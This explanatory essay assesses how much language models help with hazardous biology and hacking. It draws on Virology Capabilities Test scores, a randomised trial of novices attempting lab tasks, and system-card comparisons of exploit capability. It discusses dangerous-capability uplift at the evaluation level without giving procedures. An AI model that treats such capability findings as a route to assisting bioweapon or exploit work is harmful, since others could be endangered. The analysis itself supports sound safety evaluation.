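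Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure how much practical knowledge models have picked up. Dozens of virologists with doctoral-level expertise wrote its 322 questions about problems in laboratory work, and many of the questions include an image. Test-takers must select all the correct statements from a set and none of the others, so a guess is much less likely to be right than on WMDP. Virologists who answered questions matched to their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

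This counts strongly against the idea that models know only the names. o3 is also now an old model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Developers still use the virology test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

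But writing a question about tacit knowledge makes some of that knowledge explicit. The expert who wrote it had to notice the problem, decide which details mattered and put them into words. In a real laboratory, somebody has to do all that before asking for help. The experts' low scores are also hard to interpret. They regularly make experiments work but got most of the questions wrong, so either the questions cover unusually narrow points or success in the laboratory doesn't depend much on answering them.

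### A trial with beginners

A randomised trial can test whether this knowledge helps anyone do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports such a trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted the same laboratory tasks, including growing cells.

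The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with language models and 6.6% in the group with only the internet. Only four or five people in each group completed it, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks.

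The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with models also seemed to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

The trial rules out a transformative benefit to complete beginners from mid-2025 models, but a moderate benefit is still quite possible. It doesn't show why beginners failed. A beginner whose cells died may have received poor advice, failed to describe the problem, or understood good advice and carried it out badly. Only the first would be a limit on the model's reasoning. The trial tested beginners, and a trained biologist might gain much more from the same advice.

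### Does the answer differ by field?

The evidence suggests that hacking draws on the skills a model needs for ordinary programming, such as reading code, predicting what it will do and working out why it failed. A developer can't remove those without ruining the product. Consistent with this overlap, OpenAI first developed its safeguards for high cyber capability for a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, then extended them to a general-purpose model in March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Hazardous biology, by comparison, seems to depend partly on facts about particular organisms that few documents contain. Models trained without those documents lacked the facts but were otherwise almost as capable, and making protein models larger did little to make up for missing viral data.

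The contrast may be less sharp than this for three reasons. First, hacking also has a specialised part. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed far fewer exploits in two tests, and Opus 4.7 improved at coding without improving on CyberGym. If the last stages of exploitation depend on techniques that ordinary programmers rarely use, developers may be able to leave those out, as they can with rare biology.

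Biology has a large general component, since laboratories use many of the same methods on harmless organisms. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life sciences tests, including a gain of 7.7 points on tasks such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. As in hacking, these gains accompanied a general improvement in the model, but Anthropic does not say how much biology it added to the training.

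The system card also suggests a gap between knowing and doing in biology. On automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger in this area based on other evidence, and it reports that Opus 5 still has important limitations in long research tasks it carries out alone. Long tasks therefore distinguish the models better than short ones do in both hacking and biology.

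The most damaging objection is that researchers have measured the two fields in different ways and at different times. In hacking tests, the model runs a program, gets the result at once and tries again if it failed, sometimes for hours. In the laboratory trial, the model had only the information a beginner chose to give it, and a failed attempt could set the work back by days. Much of the apparent difference between hacking and laboratory work may come from how quickly and accurately the model gets feedback on its mistakes.

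The dates matter just as much, because the trial used models from mid-2025, while the striking hacking results came from models released in April 2026 and later. As recently as early 2026, Opus 4.6 almost never built a working Firefox exploit. Anyone judging hacking by the models in the laboratory trial would probably have concluded that cybersecurity knowledge did not translate into exploits either.
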